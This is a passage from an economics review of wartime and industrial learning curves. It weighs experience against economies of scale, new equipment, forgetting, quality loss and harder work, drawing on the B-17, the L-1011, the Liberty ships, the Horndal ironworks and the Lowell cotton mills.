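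The choice between cumulative and record output also rests on little evidence. The equation with cumulative output accounts for 96.9% of the variation in hours, compared with 97.8% for record output and 98.1% for elapsed time. Mishina prefers record output because its errors look more random from month to month. The usual test for this, the Durbin–Watson statistic, is near 2 when successive errors are unrelated and near 0 when they persist. It is 0.85 for cumulative output and 1.30 for record output, a value at which the test is inconclusive.

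While the plant was expanding, monthly output and record output were almost identical (their correlation was 0.996), so only the nine months after March 1944 can separate their effects. For those months, Mishina had to assume how much of the plant still served the B-17, and reduced its capital in a straight line to zero in May 1945. Hours per airframe reached their lowest point in August, five months after the last record, when deliveries had already fallen to about 260 a month. This counts against record output as the cause, because some improvement apparently continued without any new stretching.

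### What Boeing learned

The plant's history is stronger evidence than the regressions. Boeing had 69% of its wartime investment in Plant No. 2 in place by the end of 1941 and 96% a year later. It had equipped the plant to make 75 aircraft a month, but output rose to almost five times that rate. From mid-1942 onward, the workforce and equipment changed little while monthly output more than tripled. Economies of scale cannot explain this gain, because they require inputs to grow. The comparison is imperfect because small feeder plants added about 10% to the floor space and subcontractors' share of the work rose slightly.

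Scale and equipment are much harder to rule out for the earlier months. Ross Thomson puts productivity growth at 14% a month until mid-1942 and 4% a month afterward. At those rates, productivity roughly tripled while Boeing was still installing its machines and hiring workers, and nearly tripled again by August 1944. Thomson attributes much of the first increase to new equipment, techniques borrowed from other firms and the plant nearing its planned capacity. Fitting a single learning curve to the whole period treats both increases as the effect of experience.

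Mishina also considered whether the aircraft had become easier to build. Boeing made 1,549 engineering changes to the production versions, but most addressed problems in combat, and successive batches carried more armament. Lower quality is an equally poor explanation, because Army inspectors checked every aircraft and the B-17 had a reputation for surviving severe damage. Boeing also could not have relied on earlier experience, because in the quarter-century before the war it had built only about 2,100 aircraft, most of them smaller and not made of metal.

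Greater skill among production workers, the explanation that "learning by doing" most readily suggests, fits badly here. Many of the experienced craftsmen joined the armed forces or became supervisors. Boeing employed fewer than 1,000 women in 1941 and 16,000 by early 1944, and most of them were new to aircraft work. The plant performed best with people who had held a factory job for only a year or two. They doubtless became faster at their tasks, but the workforce was losing experienced people throughout the period.

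Mishina concludes that managers learned to move work through the plant faster. The number of aircraft under construction equals the number completed per month multiplied by the months each one spends in the plant. If each aircraft takes 0.88 months, as in 1943, a plant delivering 200 a month has 176 under construction. At 0.48 months, the average for 1944, it can deliver 362 a month with 174 under construction. A crowded factory can therefore raise its output without a larger building by shortening the time each aircraft spends inside.

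Shorter times also saved labor, because workers spent many of their paid hours waiting, moving parts or correcting mistakes. Assembly took about 80% of direct labor, and a substantial part of that went into making badly fitting parts fit. Boeing introduced templates, illustrated instructions and clearer procedures to make parts more uniform. It also divided the aircraft into more subassemblies, so more people could work on each one without getting in each other's way. Because cranes could not leave a fuselage hanging, a section could pass on its work only when the next had space, so managers had to coordinate the whole plant closely.

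Some of the saving in direct labor was a shift to other kinds of labor. The purchasing group that tracked outside parts grew from 6 people to 130. Production planning and control grew from 200 in January 1939 to 2,960 in January 1945, though the later figure includes staff working on the B-29. Direct labor hours exclude both groups, so they overstate the fall in total labor.

On this account, repeating the same work brings no further gain, because managers learn by solving the problems that come with a higher rate of output. Learning would also depend on how a firm organizes production. Ford built B-24 bombers at Willow Run, Michigan, with conveyors, permanent steel dies and other equipment designed for a very large output. The plant took a long time to run properly and had not reached peak capacity when the war ended. Mishina regards the improvement there as adjustment toward an efficiency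 already built into the plant's design. A falling curve at Willow Run would therefore have reflected mainly scale, even though the plant was building a similar aircraft for the same customer.

### Why costs rise when output falls

The increase in B-17 labor at the end of 1944 has at least three possible causes. The plant may have lost economies of scale, because the inspectors, crane operators and other workers it needed at any rate of output were serving fewer aircraft. It may have lost some experience, which is called *forgetting* even when it happens because experienced people left. Or the conversion to the B-29 may have disrupted work on the B-17. Mishina favors the first explanation but accepts that confusion from the conversion could have hidden further learning.

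The three explanations imply different outcomes if orders return. If the cause is scale, hours per unit should fall as soon as output recovers. If the cause is forgetting, they should stay high until the plant has rebuilt its experience. If the cause is disruption, they should fall once the changeover is complete, even if output stays low. This test is not possible for the B-17, because Plant No. 2 delivered its last one in April 1945.

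Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, studied an aircraft whose output fell and then recovered. Lockheed built 250 L-1011 airliners between 1970 and 1984, in a volatile market where they competed with the very similar DC-10. Yearly output ranged from 4 to 42. Labor fell to 226,000 hours on the 112th aircraft, about a sixth of what the first required, and then rose again. A learning curve fitted to the first 112 aircraft gives a learning rate of 30%, but a curve fitted to all 238 aircraft with complete records gives only 18% and fits badly.

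Economies of scale cannot explain the increase in hours per aircraft, because hours and yearly output rose together in the later part of the program. If Lockheed had been keeping idle workers through the recession, hours per aircraft should have been highest when output was lowest, but they peaked again when output did. A strike at the end of 1977 is also an unlikely cause, since that peak came in March 1980 and the strike had not changed how Lockheed built the aircraft.

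Benkard instead let experience fade. If E is the stock of experience, q is monthly output and λ is the share of experience that survives each month, then

E_t = λ·E_(t−1) + q_(t−1)

If λ is 1, no experience is lost and E is ordinary cumulative output. Benkard estimated λ at 0.96, which means 61% of the experience a firm has at the start of a year survives to the end. Hours per aircraft were proportional to the remaining experience raised to the power −0.63. At these values, a year without production would raise hours per aircraft by about 36%.

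Demand for airliners may have depended on Lockheed's costs, so Benkard relied on changes in output associated with outside conditions such as world income and the price of oil. The model also allowed for the L-1011-500, a shorter version introduced in 1978. About 70% of the experience gained on one version carried over to the other, so the first L-1011-500 needed roughly 25% more labor than another aircraft of the older type. When Benkard assumed that all experience carried over, the estimated share of experience surviving each year fell from 61% to 55%, because the extra labor needed for the new version was mistaken for forgetting.

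Adding forgetting to the ordinary learning curve cut the sum of squared errors from 15.0 to 2.9, and adding partial carryover as well cut it to 2.3. But an equation without forgetting reached 2.4 by adding a one-time increase in hours when Lockheed began building two versions side by side. Benkard rejects this alternative because production of the newer version became less efficient for about two years after its introduction, although the number of versions had not changed. The case for forgetting therefore depends more on when hours increased than on the overall fit.

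If experience fades, its effect on costs is hard to separate from that of the production rate, because the rate determines how much experience a firm keeps. At a steady rate of output, the stock E eventually stops growing, because each month's new experience only replaces what the firm loses. With λ at 0.96, it levels off at 25 times monthly output. A plant making 2 aircraft a month would end up with 50 units of experience, no matter how many aircraft it had built before. Permanently doubling the rate would eventually double the stock and cut hours by 35%, even without ordinary economies of scale. Benkard calculates that building the same number of L-1011s, all of one version, at 40 a year instead of 20 would have lowered average labor by 13%. On an ordinary learning curve, the pace would make no difference. If experience fades, a government trying to make an industry competitive would get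 only a temporary saving from a brief surge of orders.

In a growing plant, experience accumulates so quickly that forgetting is hard to detect. Benkard notes that the same smooth production data might fit a learning rate of 20% with no forgetting or 25% with some forgetting. This could explain why earlier studies of military aircraft found ordinary learning curves adequate.

Forgetting at Lockheed's rate, however, would explain little of the rise in B-17 hours. Even if Boeing had gained no new experience between August and December 1944, losing 4% a month would have left it with 85% of its stock of experience. With Lockheed's exponent, that loss would have raised hours by 11%, far less than the actual 39%. The scale effect that Mishina estimated alongside record output would raise them by about 31% as deliveries fell from 260 to 100 a month. Scale is therefore a better candidate than forgetting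 for the B-17, although the estimate of its effect comes partly from the same months and may include disruption from the B-29.

It is also unclear what an organization forgets. Benkard thinks that aircraft makers' experience resides mainly in their workers. At Lockheed, union rules let senior employees move into vacant jobs, so filling one position could move as many as ten people and require retraining. But the data do not record who left or changed jobs. Suñé and a coauthor studied another firm whose productivity fell while its cumulative output grew, and they attribute the decline to new hires who diluted its knowledge. Boeing hired inexperienced people on a far larger scale and kept improving. Its templates and procedures may have preserved what departing workers knew, or its rapid growth may have outweighed the loss. *Forgetting and the Learning Curve* (Bailey, 1989) uses a laboratory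 experiment because so many other factors interfere with evidence from interrupted production.

### Evidence for cumulative output

Production of the M-20, a Ford armored car, began in May 1943, peaked at 400 vehicles a month in September and had dropped dramatically by the following spring. Lafond and colleagues found that labor per vehicle nevertheless kept falling more or less continuously, and lay close to a straight line when plotted against cumulative output on logarithmic scales. If economies of scale had been the main cause, hours per vehicle would have risen as output fell. If learning depended on record output, as Mishina proposed, it should have stopped when output peaked in September. The decline in hours is consistent with either experience or steady progress over time, but the rate of production clearly was not the main influence.

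Lafond and colleagues report that Mishina's rejection of cumulative output does not hold for the other wartime products they studied. The B-17 may have been unusual because Boeing was converting the plant while production declined. Evidence from one vehicle cannot establish the opposite rule either, but it shows that cutting output need not raise labor costs.

*The Learning Curve and Pricing in the Chemical Processing Industries* (Lieberman, 1984) provides the best-known evidence from civilian industry, covering 37 chemical products. Chemical plants are a demanding test of whether experience lowers costs, because large tanks and reactors often cost less per unit of capacity than small ones, so an analyst might expect scale to account for most of the fall in costs. Studying many products also reduces the collinearity between time and cumulative output, because cumulative output grows much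 more over the same number of years in a fast-growing market than in a slow one.

Lieberman found a strong and consistent learning effect. Cumulative industry output and cumulative investment explained price reductions better than calendar time did. Economies of scale were statistically significant but small compared with the learning effect. These findings are hard to reconcile with the view that learning curves merely reflect economies of scale, and they count against attributing the curves entirely to steady outside progress.

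The study measures something broader than learning on the factory floor. Prices depend on competition as well as cost, and Lieberman found that market concentration strongly influenced price flexibility. Total industry output combines the experience of many firms, so its effect could include knowledge passing between them. The slope of the curve varied with research spending and capital intensity, which suggests that more than repetition was involved. The role of cumulative investment is especially hard to interpret. Building new plants gives engineers experience, but each new plant can also have better equipment than the last, which would lower costs even if nobody had learned anything from running the old ones.

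## How much did new equipment contribute to the Liberty ship gains?

The effects of investment and experience are as hard to separate in shipbuilding as in chemicals, but for decades many economists believed that the wartime Liberty ship program had separated them. The US Maritime Commission began ordering the Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel, in 1941. Over about four years, 16 yards delivered 2,699 of them, including 119 tankers, colliers and other variants. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, calls this by far the largest production run of any single ship design.

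In most of the yards, steel plates came in on the inland side and passed through a prefabrication area, where workers welded them into large sections. Cranes then lifted the sections onto the hull, which stood on a *way*, the berth where a ship is built. After each launch, the yard usually laid another keel on the empty way within 24 hours, so output depended on the number of ways and on how long each ship occupied one. Building sections inland shortened that time. It also saved labor, because workers could turn plates to the easiest position for welding, which took about a third of the direct labor.

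Output per worker rose by about 40% a year for three years. The table gives labor hours per ship, in thousands, at the four largest yards.

| Yard | First Liberty ship | Lowest figure reached | Last Liberty ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calship | 1,735 | 406 | 475 |
| Richmond No. 2 | 1,164 | 302 | 352 |
| Bethlehem-Fairfield | 1,199 | 412 | 465 |
| Oregon | 1,058 | 294 | 530 |

The California Shipbuilding Corporation of Los Angeles (Calship) delivered 336 Liberty ships. Hours per ship fell by 73% from the first to the last, or about 14% for each doubling of cumulative output.

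Several features made the program look like an experiment. The yards built essentially one design for one customer, and they started at different dates, which helps to separate the effects of experience from those of calendar time. Rapping (1965), in *Learning and World War II Production Functions*, argued that the extreme conditions of the war would make learning easier to isolate. The yards recruited workers who had never built ships and put them under managers who had succeeded elsewhere but were also new to shipbuilding. The economist Robert Lucas, whom Thompson quotes, called the Liberty ship data the best evidence available on productivity growth on the job and praised "the cleanness of the experiment". But the unusual conditions Rapping listed also included mass-production techniques, which required cranes, welding machines and large workshops.

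### Berths as a measure of capital

Searle's *Productivity Changes in Selected Wartime Shipbuilding Programs* (1945) first brought the gains to economists' attention. In individual yards, hours per ship fell by 12–24% with each doubling of cumulative output. These are ordinary learning rates, not adjusted for equipment.

Rapping went further and estimated a production function from the monthly deliveries of 15 yards:

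Q = A·e^(ht)·W^α·L^β·Y^γ

Here Q is the month's deliveries in deadweight tons (a measure of carrying capacity), L is hours of labor, Y is the yard's cumulative output, W is the number of ways in operation, and e^(ht) is a time trend. The experience elasticity γ averaged 0.23 over six regressions. With the same labor and number of ways, doubling a yard's cumulative output would therefore raise its monthly output by about 17%, with estimates ranging from 11% to 34% across the regressions. The time trend had no significant effect, so steady progress from outside the yards did not seem to explain the gains.

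Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, found a much larger elasticity of 0.44, or 36% more output per doubling of cumulative output. They also controlled for worker turnover, which left Rapping's main findings intact.

Both regressions measured capital by the number of ways, which hardly changed in any one yard and so could not account for a large rise in output there. Calship, for example, had approval for 14 ways by April 1941 and operated 16 at its peak. If a yard bought bigger cranes or more welding machines, their effect would appear in the regression as the effect of some other rising variable, most likely cumulative output. Rapping knew the data were limited and urged "extreme caution" in interpreting the results, but Thompson notes that later authors rarely heeded the warning.

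### What the yards bought

*How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson 2001) is the published successor to the 1997 paper. It uses National Archives records to reconstruct investment at six yards. The yards began building ships before their cranes and workshops were ready, and the Maritime Commission authorized almost two-thirds of the final capital well into the program. The 1997 version gives the dates for Calship.

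| Date of authorization | Amount ($ million) | Purpose | Stage of production |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 10, 1941 | 4.8 | Six ways and supporting facilities | Work on the yard begins |
| April 10, 1941 | 4.3 | Eight more ways and supporting facilities | No keels laid |
| January 16, 1942 | 2.8 | More prefabrication space, electrical and automatic welding facilities | About 20 keels laid, 5 ships launched |
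| June 16, 1942 | 1.9 | Larger cranes, more welding equipment | 50 keels laid |
| Various, May 1941 to January 1943 | 8.2 | Other additions | Production under way |
| April 1943 | 4.7 | Mainly conversion to the larger Victory ship | Productivity close to its peak |

The Commission authorized $26.7 million in total, but only $9.1 million of it, about a third, before Calship laid its first keel in May 1941. The last item was largely for a different product and probably did little for the Liberty ships. Excluding that item, later spending still makes up 59% of the total. The number of ways rose only from 14 to 16.

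Crane capacity was the main limit on the size of prefabricated sections, so larger cranes let workers do more of the work off the ways. Of seven large yards, the four with above-average productivity had an average of 41 tons of crane capacity and 44,500 square feet of prefabrication space per way, compared with 27 tons and 27,700 square feet at the other three. Machinery spending fits this pattern less well, because Bethlehem-Fairfield spent the most per way but had below-average productivity. Comparing yards cannot prove that equipment caused the improvement within each one, but it suggests that the number of ways is a poor measure of a yard's equipment and space.

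The first ships came out of unfinished yards. The South Portland yard in Maine laid its first keel in September 1941. In early January 1942 it was building four ships but had received only five of its seven planned cranes, and three of those were working. Workers were welding two of the ships largely by hand. Vice Admiral Vickery, the Commission's vice-chairman, told Congress that it took about a year to put in a yard and "get really producing". During that year the yard's methods changed as its equipment arrived, so output per worker would probably have risen even if nobody's skills had improved.

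At Calship, the 20th ship took 157 days from keel laying to delivery, and the 21st, begun two weeks later, took 119. Thompson infers that the prefabrication facilities had by then become available to every way, and in the 1997 version attributes the whole fall in hours over the first 20 ships, about 45%, to the completion of the yard. That attribution is an assumption, and the early figures fit a learning curve just as well, since a steady learning rate of 14% would have cut hours by about half between the 1st ship and the 21st. Workers were learning while the yard was being completed, and nobody recorded how many hours of labor the lack of cranes added.

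### Adding capital to the regression

Thompson's estimate of the experience elasticity in production functions for the six yards fell from 0.493 to 0.291 when the new data on capital were included. With capital included, doubling experience raises output by 22% rather than 41%. Capital deepening, the growth of equipment and buildings per worker, accounted for about two-fifths of the original elasticity.

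The formula for a missing factor shows how much capital would have to grow to produce a change of this size. The elasticity fell by 0.202, and the estimated effect of capital was 0.743, meaning that 1% more capital went with about 0.74% more output. Dividing the first number by the second gives

(0.493 − 0.291)/0.743 ≈ 0.27

So the bias is the size we would expect if capital grew by about 0.27% for every 1% rise in experience, after allowing for labor. Calship's totals give a rough check. Its authorized capital rose to 2.9 times the original amount while cumulative output went from 1 ship to 336, and the ratio of the logarithms of these two increases is 0.18. That is lower than 0.27 but of the same order, and capital in use must have grown faster than authorized capital because the yard started out half built.

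An effect of 0.743 is large for capital. Economists often assume a figure near 0.3, as in the production function with equipment per worker held constant. If the true effect were 0.3 and capital still grew by 0.27% for each 1% of experience, the correction would be only 0.08. The experience elasticity would then be about 0.41, so doubling experience would raise output by 33%. Capital may have mattered more than usual in these yards, since a shortage of cranes could delay all the other work. But the estimate for capital may also include some of the effect of experience.

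In these data, it is easy to mistake the effect of capital for an effect of cumulative output. At Calship, the correlation between the logarithms of authorized capital and cumulative output was 0.91. In the 1997 version, Thompson estimated Rapping's equation for Calship alone and found an elasticity of 0.30 for cumulative output. Replacing cumulative output with authorized capital gave 0.34. With variables this similar, a regression can do little to separate their effects. Authorized capital had a correlation of only 0.72 with the date, so a time trend could not remove its effect, which helps explain why Rapping's time trend made no difference.

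Authorizations are also a crude guide to the equipment in use, because they record when officials approved spending. A crane approved in January might not be working until summer. Thompson therefore smoothed capital as a function of time. The earlier version used one such procedure, which assumed that work began ten days after each authorization and that the yard then added $1 million of productive capital a month. Smoothing is more realistic than letting all the equipment appear at once, but it replaces the irregular arrival of machines with steady growth. The smoothed series therefore can't show whether output jumped just after a large crane started work, which would have been good evidence for an effect of capital. Smoothed capital also behaves partly like a time trend, so its estimated effect can include other improvements that happened over the same period.

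Other omissions push the estimate for experience up. The regression omits training and research, both of which were changing how the yards worked. A trade journal reported in 1942 that new automatic welding techniques had raised production by up to 100%. Steel supply may also have mattered, because many people at the time believed that shortages were limiting production in 1942. If supplies later improved, they would have raised output while experience was also growing. The surviving records of steel stocks are too incomplete to test this. The estimate of 22% per doubling could therefore be too low, if the estimated effect of capital includes some learning, or too high, if the estimated effect of experience includes training and research.

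Thompson reached a much stronger conclusion in 1997, that a breakdown of productivity growth at Calship "left no room for learning by doing". Thompson excluded the first 20 ships and related hours per ship to capital and total employment. A 1% increase in capital was associated with a 1.6% fall in hours per ship. By the end of the program, new capital had accounted for a 70% reduction in hours and employment growth for a 30% increase. On average, only about 5% of the reduction in hours remained unexplained.

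That calculation cannot show that learning was absent, because the equation did not include experience as a separate cause. To correct for errors in measured capital, Thompson used only the part of the variation in capital that the date and cumulative output could predict. This correction works only if the date and cumulative output affect hours solely through capital, which assumes that there was no learning. If workers did learn, the procedure attributes their gains to capital. The size of the result suggests that something like this happened, since it implies that a yard with 10% more equipment would need about 14% fewer hours for each ship. The 2001 estimate of 0.291 is more informative because its equation includes both experience and capital.

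### Did experience show the yards what to buy?

Thompson's figures could all be correct and the interpretation still open to dispute, because managers may have bought better cranes after learning from the first ships where work was piling up. Experience would then have raised productivity partly through capital, and holding capital constant would remove part of the effect under study. Vickery's testimony to Congress gives this some support. He said that extra spending often resulted from "everybody thinking of something new they wanted". According to the historian Frederic Lane, Vickery also travelled between yards, telling each what others were doing better.

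Thompson replies that the large investments followed unexpected orders. The government expanded the program after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and on January 16, 1942, Calship won a contract for 109 more ships and the Commission authorized $2.8 million for the yard. Heavy losses to torpedoes in the Atlantic that spring led to more orders. On June 16, Calship received a contract for 60 ships, and another major authorization came the same day. Officials gave the same reason in their own papers, writing that the January spending was meant to speed up the enlarged program and the June spending to deliver as many ships as the site allowed.

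This is good evidence about why the money came when it did, but weaker evidence about why the yard spent it on particular things. In January 1942 Calship had about 20 keels' worth of experience, which may well have influenced the decision to buy welding equipment and prefabrication space instead of more ways. A new yard with the same budget might have chosen worse. The contracts also depended partly on performance. Lane reports that when the Commission was considering further orders and investment, it turned to the West Coast because of the region's "outstanding record". Yards that were already productive were therefore more likely to receive both orders and investment, a form of reverse causality much like the one Ilzetzki found in the choice of aircraft plants.

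Which estimate is more useful depends on the decision. If a government plans to order twice as many ships and pay for whatever equipment the yards then request, the larger elasticity may be the better guide, although it would still include the effects of training, research and everything else the wartime yards received. If the government orders the ships but provides no new equipment, the estimate that holds capital constant is the relevant one. Treating the larger elasticity as a free benefit of production would ignore the cost of the equipment. At Calship, this would leave out some $17.6 million of later spending, about the price of six or seven of the yard's last Liberty ships.

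### Faster ships and cracked hulls

A fall in hours per ship is a gain in productivity only if the ships are equally good. On January 16, 1943, a new tanker, the *Schenectady*, broke nearly in two while lying in calm water at a dock in Oregon. Ten vessels had already suffered equally serious fractures. Thompson found that more than 13% of Liberty ships developed fractures. At Calship, 63 of 306 standard ships did, and 19 of those 63 had damage severe enough to endanger or destroy the vessel.

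Speed contributed to the problem. Yards paid bonuses for fast work, and some welders put unmelted electrodes or pieces of iron in a joint and covered them with a thin weld. Supervisors missed many of these defects. Early in 1942, the American Bureau of Shipping, which coordinated safety inspections, had told inspectors and yards that the country needed serviceable ships quickly more than it needed fully durable ones. Faster automatic welding also weakened some critical joints.

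Thompson tested the connection using Calship's records for individual ships, relating the chance of a fracture to the direct labor that went into each ship. The calculation allowed for how long the ship served, when the yard laid its keel, and whether that was before or after the design changes of spring 1943. Ships that took less labor were more likely to crack. For those begun before the design changes, the predicted chance of a fracture over two and a half years of service rose from about zero at 1.25 million direct hours to almost one in three at 350,000. The design changes cut the chance at 350,000 hours to about one in ten. The relationship held after allowing for the ship's place in the production sequence, so it does not simply reflect deterioration over time. However, it does not prove that haste caused every fracture, because the ships that took the fewest hours also relied most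 on prefabrication and automatic welding.

Poor welding introduces measurement error into a learning curve. The analyst counts a ship with weak joints as equal to a sound one, so part of the work the yard left undone appears as improved productivity. The error grows as hours fall, and the regression's estimate of the effect of experience includes it.

Thompson estimated the loss from fractures in hours of labor. In the 1997 version, a severe fracture requires 150,000 hours of repairs and two months out of service, and a less serious one requires 50,000 hours and one month. For a ship that took 450,000 hours to build and would serve for 30 months, two lost months are equivalent to 30,000 hours of building labor, so the total loss is 180,000 hours for a severe fracture and 65,000 for a lesser one. With Calship's mixture of the two, the average is about 100,000 hours. If the ship has a one-in-three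 chance of cracking, the expected loss is about 33,000 hours, compared with a saving of nearly 1.3 million hours since the yard's first ship.

The correction is therefore small, only about 5–6% of measured productivity growth in the 2001 study. The costs per fracture are guesses that leave out crews and cargoes, but Thompson reports that widely different guesses left the conclusion unchanged. Declining quality explains much less of the yards' rising productivity than new equipment does.

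### How quickly did the yards forget?

The Liberty ships also became the leading evidence that organizations lose experience rapidly. Argote and colleagues found that knowledge gained through production depreciated so fast that cumulative output greatly overstated how much remained. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, an online essay, quotes César Hidalgo, who summarizes their estimates as a loss of about 15–25% a month. At those rates, a yard that stopped building ships would retain 3–14% of its experience after a year.

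With forgetting this rapid, a yard's stock of experience would mostly reflect its recent rate of production. At a steady rate of production, losses of 15–25% a month would cap the stock at four to seven months' output, compared with 25 months' output at Lockheed's rate of forgetting.

At each of the four largest yards, the last Liberty ship took more labor than the one that had taken the least, by 13–17% at three of them and by 80% at Oregon. In a regression that allows for forgetting, such a rise can appear as lost knowledge. But the yards were also changing what they built. Calship built only standard Liberty ships until April 1943. Its hours per ship then became erratic while it built 30 tankers, and it later switched to Victory ships. If an analyst counts a tanker as another standard ship, the extra labor looks like forgetting. Similarly, treating the shorter L-1011 as the same aircraft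 as the original would have inflated Benkard's estimated rate of forgetting at Lockheed.

Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used archival records to construct better data, which made it possible to account for changes in the product mix, try other forms of the learning curve and examine the link between forgetting and labor turnover. The new estimates of the forgetting rate were much lower than the earlier ones, and Thompson concludes that the true rate may well be zero. Hidalgo puts the new estimates at 3–6% a month, so a yard would keep 48–69% of its experience after a year without production. Benkard's estimate for Lockheed, a loss of 4% a month, falls within that range.

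Research on other production data suggests the same weakness in the high estimates of forgetting. *Organizational and individual learning and forgetting* uses a firm's internal records and finds that omitting variables can produce large but spurious rates of forgetting. Simpler explanations accounted for the changes in productivity at least as well. In the shipyards, the slower rates of forgetting also make ordinary cumulative output a more reasonable measure of experience, since a yard would have retained most of what it learned in one year for much of the next.

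## What lay behind the gains at Horndal, Lowell and a chemical producer?

New cranes and workshops explain much of the improvement in the wartime shipyards, so plants that improved without buying equipment are especially interesting. The best known is the ironworks at Horndal in central Sweden. Its owners made no significant investment from 1935 to 1950, yet output per labor hour rose by about 2% a year, or 35% in total. The Swedish economist Erik Lundberg reported this in 1961, and economists have since called productivity growth without investment the *Horndal effect*.

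Arrow (1962), in *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing*, wrote that the growth at Horndal "can only be imputed to learning from experience". This argument by elimination works only if nothing else changed there, including how hard people worked and which jobs the company sent to the plant.

The Horndal case also fits Arrow's own theory awkwardly. Arrow's model measured experience by cumulative investment, so a works that bought no new machines gained no experience. Wright's law, which uses cumulative output, fits little better if the works was already old. If Horndal had made the same amount every year for 60 years by 1935, and continued to do so, its cumulative output would have grown by only 25% by 1950. A 35% gain in productivity would then imply an experience elasticity of about 1.3, whereas the shipyard estimates were all between 0.2 and 0.5.

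### What changed at Horndal

Genberg (1992) later studied the Horndal works in detail, and Hendel and Spiegel (2013) summarize the findings in *Tweaking and the Horndal effect*. The company made minor alterations to its equipment, introduced central planning, divided tasks differently among the plants in its group, and got more effort from its workers. Genberg concluded that "pure productivity growth" accounted for only a small part of the gains.

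A change in how tasks were divided between plants could have raised productivity at Horndal without making any job more efficient. If half of a plant's tonnage takes 10 hours a ton and the other half takes 20, the average is 15. Moving the slower half to another plant lowers the average to 10, although each kind of work takes as long as before. The other plant's average would probably rise, but nobody studying Horndal alone would see that.

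Experience may still have contributed to the growth at Horndal, because running the old equipment for years could have shown managers which small alterations were worth making. But Genberg's findings remove the reason for inferring learning, which was that nothing else seemed to explain the growth.

Hendel and Spiegel had much better records for a more recent steel plant, which melts scrap and casts it into bars called billets. Between January 1997 and September 2008, its daily output rose from around 300 tons to around 600. The plant used the same furnace throughout, ran day and night and lost almost no workers. Its daily output is the product of three quantities:

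output = share of time running × batches per full day of running × tons per batch

Until 2001 most of the gain came from uptime, which rose from below 80% to above 95% as the plant cut delays for repairs and maintenance. Batches per day then began to rise, and tons per batch followed after 2004.

Hendel and Spiegel compared the timing of these gains with changes at the plant. They attributed a 14.4% increase in output to an incentive scheme for workers and a 19.7% increase to better equipment, which together raise output by 37%. The remaining growth of 2.9% a year adds about another 40% over the period. About half of the growth therefore had no identified cause, even though the plant's data were unusually good.

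The division between causes is approximate because the firm adjusted its incentive scheme twice after improving the equipment, so the effects of the changes overlap in time. Hendel and Spiegel also suspect that new equipment reaches its potential only after many small adjustments. If so, some of the unexplained growth was a delayed result of investment.

Managers at the plant credited "tweaking", or small experiments with things like how to feed scrap into the furnace and when to perform each task. Hendel and Spiegel distinguish this kind of learning from Arrow's because it seems to depend on trying new methods rather than on past output itself. Workers proposed most of the changes, after an early period of hostile relations with management had ended. A plant with the same cumulative output but worse labor relations might have improved much less.

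Deliberate programs can produce similar gains much faster. Hendel and Spiegel describe a study by Das and colleagues (2012) of India's largest rail mill, which risked losing its position as the only supplier to Indian Railways. Between 2000 and 2003 the mill introduced programs to train and motivate workers and reduce absences. Output per shift rose by 28%, and delays caused by workers' mistakes fell by 43%. Das and colleagues attributed more than half of the increase in output to training.

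### Learning or harder work at Lowell

David (1973), in *The Horndal Effect in Lowell, 1834–1856*, found that productivity at a cotton mill in Lowell, Massachusetts, grew at a rate similar to Horndal's for about two decades without investment in new machinery. He attributed the growth to learning by doing.

The first workers in the New England mills were mostly farmers' daughters, who could read but soon left. During this period, Irish immigrants with less schooling gradually replaced them and stayed longer. Many historians had regarded this as a decline in the quality of labor. Leunig (2003), in *Piece rates and learning*, explains that David saw it as an improvement, because time on the job mattered more to productivity than schooling.

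David had already faced the choice between measuring experience by time and by output in a 1970 study of American cotton firms, which examined whether learning justified a tariff on imported cloth. Ishikawa (1973), in *Conceptualization of Learning by Doing*, notes that the correlation between David's two measures, cumulative output and cumulative time, was 0.999. Doubling experience raised productivity by about 20% if the measure was time, and by far less if it was output. David preferred time, partly because 20% was close to the figures for other industries. Ishikawa replied that figures from other industries and periods were not relevant to cotton. The choice matters for the tariff because a tariff can increase a mill's output but not its years of operation. Ishikawa concluded that the evidence did not favor either measure.

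Lazonick and Brush (1985) re-examined Lowell in *The Horndal Effect in Early U.S. Manufacturing*, using detailed production and payroll records. According to Hendel and Spiegel, the study attributed the gain to a "production-relations" effect, in which relations between managers and workers led people to work harder. Leunig reads the same study as strengthening David's case, because it also found that workers' experience was an important influence on productivity. These readings are compatible, since weavers could have become more skilled while managers demanded more of them.

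Harder work is a confound that ordinary data conceal, because mills recorded hours but not the pace of work. If managers raise the pace year after year as cumulative output grows, the resulting gains will appear in a regression as an effect of experience. These savings also differ from savings due to skill because they require more effort from workers, who may demand higher pay or leave when they find better jobs.

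Equipment may also have played some part. Leunig cites Davis and Stettler, who credited productivity growth in the region's mills to better machinery, such as belt drives in place of gears. Nickless found that capital per worker was rising and therefore questioned the emphasis on skill.

### More looms for each weaver

Bessen (2003), in *Technology and Learning by Factory Workers*, offers an explanation that connects skill with capital per worker. In 1842 Lowell firms began assigning three looms to each weaver instead of two. Hendel and Spiegel report that the mill went on to four after 1851. With a fixed number of looms, assigning more to each weaver raises capital per worker without any investment.

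A third loom is useful only if the weaver can keep it running. Bessen (2008), in *More Machines or Better Machines?*, modeled the work as a series of interruptions. Thread breaks, bobbins run out of yarn, and the loom stands idle until the weaver reaches it and fixes the problem. If k is the number of looms per weaver, s the output of a loom that never stops, and u the share of time it actually runs, then

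output per weaver-hour = k·s·u

In Bessen's example, a loom that can make 4 yards of cloth an hour makes 3 if it runs 75% of the time, so a weaver tending two looms makes 6. A third loom would raise this to 9 if all three still ran 75% of the time, but the looms now stand idle longer before the weaver can attend to them. If they run 65% of the time, the weaver makes 7.8 yards an hour, a gain of 30%. If they run less than 50% of the time, the weaver makes less cloth with three looms than with two.

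New weavers might keep a loom running only 20% of the time, because they worked slowly, caused errors and noticed problems late. How long they stayed therefore mattered a great deal to the mill, since three months of training would take up a quarter of a one-year stay but only a twelfth of a three-year stay. Bessen found that literate workers learned faster but local residents stayed longer, and that the changes of 1842 would not have been profitable earlier.

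As in the shipyards, a regression that holds capital per worker constant could therefore remove part of the effect of experience. But the benefit of skill depended on how long workers stayed, and a mill's cumulative output could grow for years without its workers staying any longer.

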